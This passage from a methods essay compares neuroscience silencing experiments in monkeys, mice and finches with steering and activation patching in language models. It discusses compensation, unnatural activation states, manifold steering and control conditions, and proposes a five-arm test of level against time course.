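| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% (p = 0.002) | 3.7% (p = 0.16) |

LIP predicted choices better than MT did but mattered much less for behaviour. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval for LIP from roughly a 2% gain to a 9% loss, so an effect close to the size of MT's is very unlikely.

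Electrode recordings confirmed that the drug had silenced nearby neurons. The drug also changed the monkeys' behaviour on another task, in which they could look at either of two remembered targets. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere reduced choices of the target on the opposite side by 8.9% and made eye movements to that side less accurate. Katz and colleagues therefore had a positive control, which many null results in language models lack.

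LIP's activity could be informative without contributing to the decision. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate these properties. They define the sensitivity of a neural response r to a feature s as

I(s; r) / H(s)

H(s) is the uncertainty about s, and I(s; r) is how much of that uncertainty r removes. A sensitivity of 1 means that r reveals s completely. Whether the rest of the brain uses r is a separate property, called functionality. An area that merely monitors the animal's own behaviour could have high sensitivity without being functional. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's signals may come from feedback or extensive training, but allow that other areas could perform the same function in parallel.

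### Stimulation and compensation

Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen had earlier shifted monkeys' choices by electrically stimulating clusters of LIP neurons (*Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, 2006). Katz and colleagues object that electrical stimulation can also activate connected areas, so the shift may have originated outside LIP.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that the earlier silencing experiments had missed a temporary effect. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as those experiments had, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys, and tracked the monkeys' choices through each session. Two monkeys judged motion, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

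At first, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often. In sessions with a clear early bias, they answered correctly about 60% of the time when the correct target was on that side and 80 to 100% when it was on the other. The bias had nearly disappeared after 500 trials, and it was weaker in later sessions for the three monkeys that received muscimol. The neurons remained silent throughout each session, so other parts of the brain must have compensated.

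Selecting sessions for their early bias exaggerates the later decline, because an extreme starting value is partly due to chance. But chance would produce a drop right after the first hundred trials, and the bias usually faded over several hundred trials.

Averaging over a session can hide such an effect. If a bias starts at 20 percentage points and falls steadily to zero by trial 500, its average over 1,000 trials is 5 points. But Katz and colleagues looked for signs of compensation within and across sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues think that the earlier experiments silenced too few of the relevant neurons, and that the easily visible motion in Katz and colleagues' display may have discouraged the monkeys from accumulating evidence.

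Jeurissen and colleagues make a good case that LIP has a causal role, but their case that its ramp has one is weaker. Silencing LIP mainly biased the choices, and its effect on sensitivity varied between monkeys. They compare the bias to a change in prior probability, which in the model above would shift the starting value of X and leave the evidence at each step unchanged. Weaker accumulation would normally reduce sensitivity, but they argue that with one hemisphere intact, weaker accumulation in the other might also appear mostly as a bias. The distinction between level and slope is therefore unresolved in LIP too.

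An intervention can also change the decision without changing the ramp, by altering how much evidence a choice requires. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* silenced one side of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure involved in eye movements. In a model fitted to the choices and response times, this raised the evidence bound for choices towards the affected side by 31.9%.

### One hemisphere or both

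An experiment on mice shows how to test for redundancy directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this work, from 2016 by Li and colleagues, on the anterior lateral motor cortex, where activity during a delay predicts the mouse's next movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity left its usual course but quickly returned to it once the silencing ended. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended.

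Together, the one-sided and two-sided silencing results suggest that either hemisphere can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. The one-sided result alone could also mean that each hemisphere has an attractor that pulls its own activity back, but then each should also have recovered after two-sided silencing.

The same comparison would be useful in language models because they can keep a fact in the hidden states of several tokens, as Dai, Gao and colleagues found. Recovery can even happen within a single pass through the network. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when experimenters remove attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that depends on the input. The change in output therefore understates what the heads normally contribute.

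Sudden interventions can also exaggerate a component's importance. Temporarily silencing one song area in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same area. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream. Steering and patching are sudden in a similar way because the later layers were not trained on the edited activations. A large effect may therefore come partly from disrupting those layers.

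### States that no prompt produces

An edit may also succeed by putting the model into an unnatural state. To prove that steered activations almost never match those from any prompt, Mishra and colleagues consider the following quantity for two prompts:

g = ‖steered activation for prompt A − ordinary activation for prompt B‖²

In many transformers, g is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, which randomly chosen weights have zero probability of landing in. Mishra and colleagues show that g is not zero everywhere, and they rely on an earlier result that the argument still holds after ordinary training. The proof covers random and difference-in-means steering vectors. A vector designed to produce a match at one token almost surely fails to produce one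 at the next.

Mishra and colleagues also tested three models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. A search that tries every possible token at each position recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but failed at the first token for all the steered ones. When they made the search accept the nearest token each time, it usually returned the original prompt, which produced ordinary, unsteered replies. The steered activations were unnatural, but closer to those of the original prompt than to those of any alternative the search considered.

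The theorem is a good reason not to assume that prompting can produce everything steering can. But harmless edits also produce activations that don't exactly match natural ones, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered activation comes to a natural one.

### Staying near natural activations

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether edits work better when they stay near natural activations. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer. The seven averages lay around a loop, in the order of the week. They fitted a smooth curve, the activation manifold, through these points and compared two routes between any two days:

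straight route: h(u) = (1 − u)·h_start + u·h_end

curved route: h(u) = s((1 − u)·a_start + u·a_end)

Here, a is a position along the curve, s converts that position into an activation, and u runs from 0 to 1. If the loop were a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the centre, far from every day. The curved route would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

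The model's answers followed this picture. Along the curved route, probability moved smoothly from one day to the next, while along the straight route it jumped between days that aren't adjacent. To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary answer probabilities and calculated the distance of each steered output from it:

distance(p, q) = −log Σ √(p_i·q_i)

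where p is the steered output and q the nearest point on the curve. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 0.51 for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Over the whole route, it averaged 0.34 for curved steering and 0.93 for straight steering. Months, letters and ages gave similar results, and the improvement averaged a factor of 2.8 across the four tasks.

They also chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path fitted the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

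The points on the fitted curve almost certainly match no prompt exactly either, yet they produced much more natural outputs. This supports judging edits by how far they stray from natural activations. The evidence is limited because layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer network, where we expect activations and outputs to correspond closely. The two routes also have nearly the same endpoints, so the curve's advantage is mainly at intermediate settings. The variable u measures progress between edit settings, not time in the text, so the experiment shows that the shape of activation space matters but doesn't test whether the order of activations across tokens does.

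### When a full patch only copies an answer

A patch uses a natural activation, but its success can still be misleading. The patch in *Causal Tongue-Tie* that corrected more than half of Qwen's wrong answers was one of four edits to the same 42 yes-or-no questions:

| Edit at the last prompt token, last layer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Activation from a similar question answered correctly | 24 (57.1%) |
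| Activation from a randomly chosen question | 13 (31.0%) |
| Average difference added to the original activation | 8 (19.0%) |
| The question's own activation written back | 0 |

A full replacement after the last layer makes the model give the donor question's answer, whatever the original question was. The 57.1% therefore shows how often the two paired questions happened to have the same correct answer. This means the gap between the first row and the third doesn't support the paper's interpretation that the useful information is specific to each question and that a single direction can't capture it.

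The random patches fit a similar explanation. The model answered "yes" to 67.5% of the full set of 80 questions, although "yes" was correct for only 47.5%. From these figures, "yes" should be the correct answer to about 13 of the 42 questions it got wrong. An edit that always produced "yes" would correct about 13, the same number as the random patches did. The paper attributes the random patches' 31.0% correction rate to a bias towards "yes".

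The mean direction may have done poorly because some pairs need a push from "yes" to "no" and others need the reverse, so averaging the differences partly cancels them out. To test whether the activation contains a solution or just an answer, an experimenter could patch an earlier layer and use donors with the opposite answer, as Shih and colleagues did when they checked for copied signs.

### Random directions and the text route

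Comparing an edit with random edits of the same size helps rule out the possibility that it changed behaviour merely by disrupting the model. Assefa and Cho (*Hidden Commitment*, 2026) gave a small Qwen model pairs of contradictory documents and steered which one it relied on. Without steering, the model used the second document in 51.5% of cases. Steering along a mean-difference direction raised this to 74.7%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 32.2%. Random directions left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. Disruption alone would be unlikely to have opposite effects when the edit's sign is reversed, so this is strong evidence that the direction can control the choice.

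The control doesn't show how the edit has its effect, though. The edit may work only through the text, and whether the activation trajectory then counts as a cause depends on what the experimenter holds fixed.

Jalaldoust and Zabeh give a rule for deciding from a causal diagram whether a signal is a cause of an outcome or epiphenomenal, given a set of predictors. The rule is to delete the arrows into the signal, unless the signal affects one of the predictors, and then check whether the predictors block every remaining path from the signal to the outcome. Suppose the prompt affects both the projection and the act, and the projection affects the act only by changing the text. If the prompt is the only predictor, the path through the text is open, so the projection is a cause. If the predictors also include the text, they block that path, and the projection counts as epiphenomenal *given the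 text*. Both conclusions are correct, but an experimenter needs the first to predict whether steering will change the act.

### A test of level against time course

The replay test described earlier compares a recorded trajectory with shuffled and flat versions, but these may require pushes of different sizes. To equalise them, an experimenter can add a chosen course d_t to the projection instead of forcing it to particular values. The mean square of the additions splits into two parts:

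average of d_t² = (average of d_t)² + variance of d_t

A constant addition of s has no variance, so its whole size goes into changing the level. A course with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s is equally large, but its whole size goes into changing the shape. Let g_t be a rising course with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The experiment would then have five arms:

| Arm | Addition at token t |
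|---|---|
| Level | s |
| Time course | s·g_t |
| Shuffled order | The values of s·g_t in random order |
| Random direction | Each of the above, along unrelated directions |
| Sham | 0, with the model's own activation written back |

Over ten tokens with s = 2, the level arm adds 2 at every token, and the time-course arm adds values that rise in equal steps from −3.1 to 3.1. The experimenter should also run each arm with its sign reversed, to compare a rising course with a falling one.

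The rising sequence ends higher than most shuffled ones, which could matter if the model uses only the last few values. Another test condition should therefore keep those values in place and shuffle the rest.

The experimenter should run every condition twice, once with the text held fixed up to the decision and once with the model writing freely. They should try several layers and token positions, first separately and then together, and include a full replacement at each site as a positive control. They must also record the projection after the edit, in the layers above and at later tokens, to check that the edit took effect and lasted as long as intended. It is uncertain whether Akarlar's layer-0 patches did so.

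To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 30% to 40% in how often the behaviour occurs, each arm needs about 350 runs. The results would then have fairly clear interpretations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the level arm works | The average level matters |
| The time course works, but shuffling removes the effect even with the last values in place | The order matters |
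| The time course works, and shuffling the earlier values makes no difference | The level near the decision matters |
| Time course and shuffled order work equally well, whatever the sign | Peaks or volatility matter |
| Random directions work as well as the chosen one | The edit disrupts the model |
| The edit works only when the model writes freely | The effect goes through the text |
| Single sites fail but editing them together works | The model holds redundant copies |
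| The effect fades while the edit remains in place | Other components compensate |
| Nothing works except full replacement | The model uses other information at that site |

More than one of these could be true at once. For example, if both the level and the order matter, the level and time-course arms would both work, and comparing their effects would show which matters more at that size of edit. If even full replacement fails at every site, the experimenter should first suspect the choice of sites or the code, because replacing everything that distinguishes two runs has to change the output.
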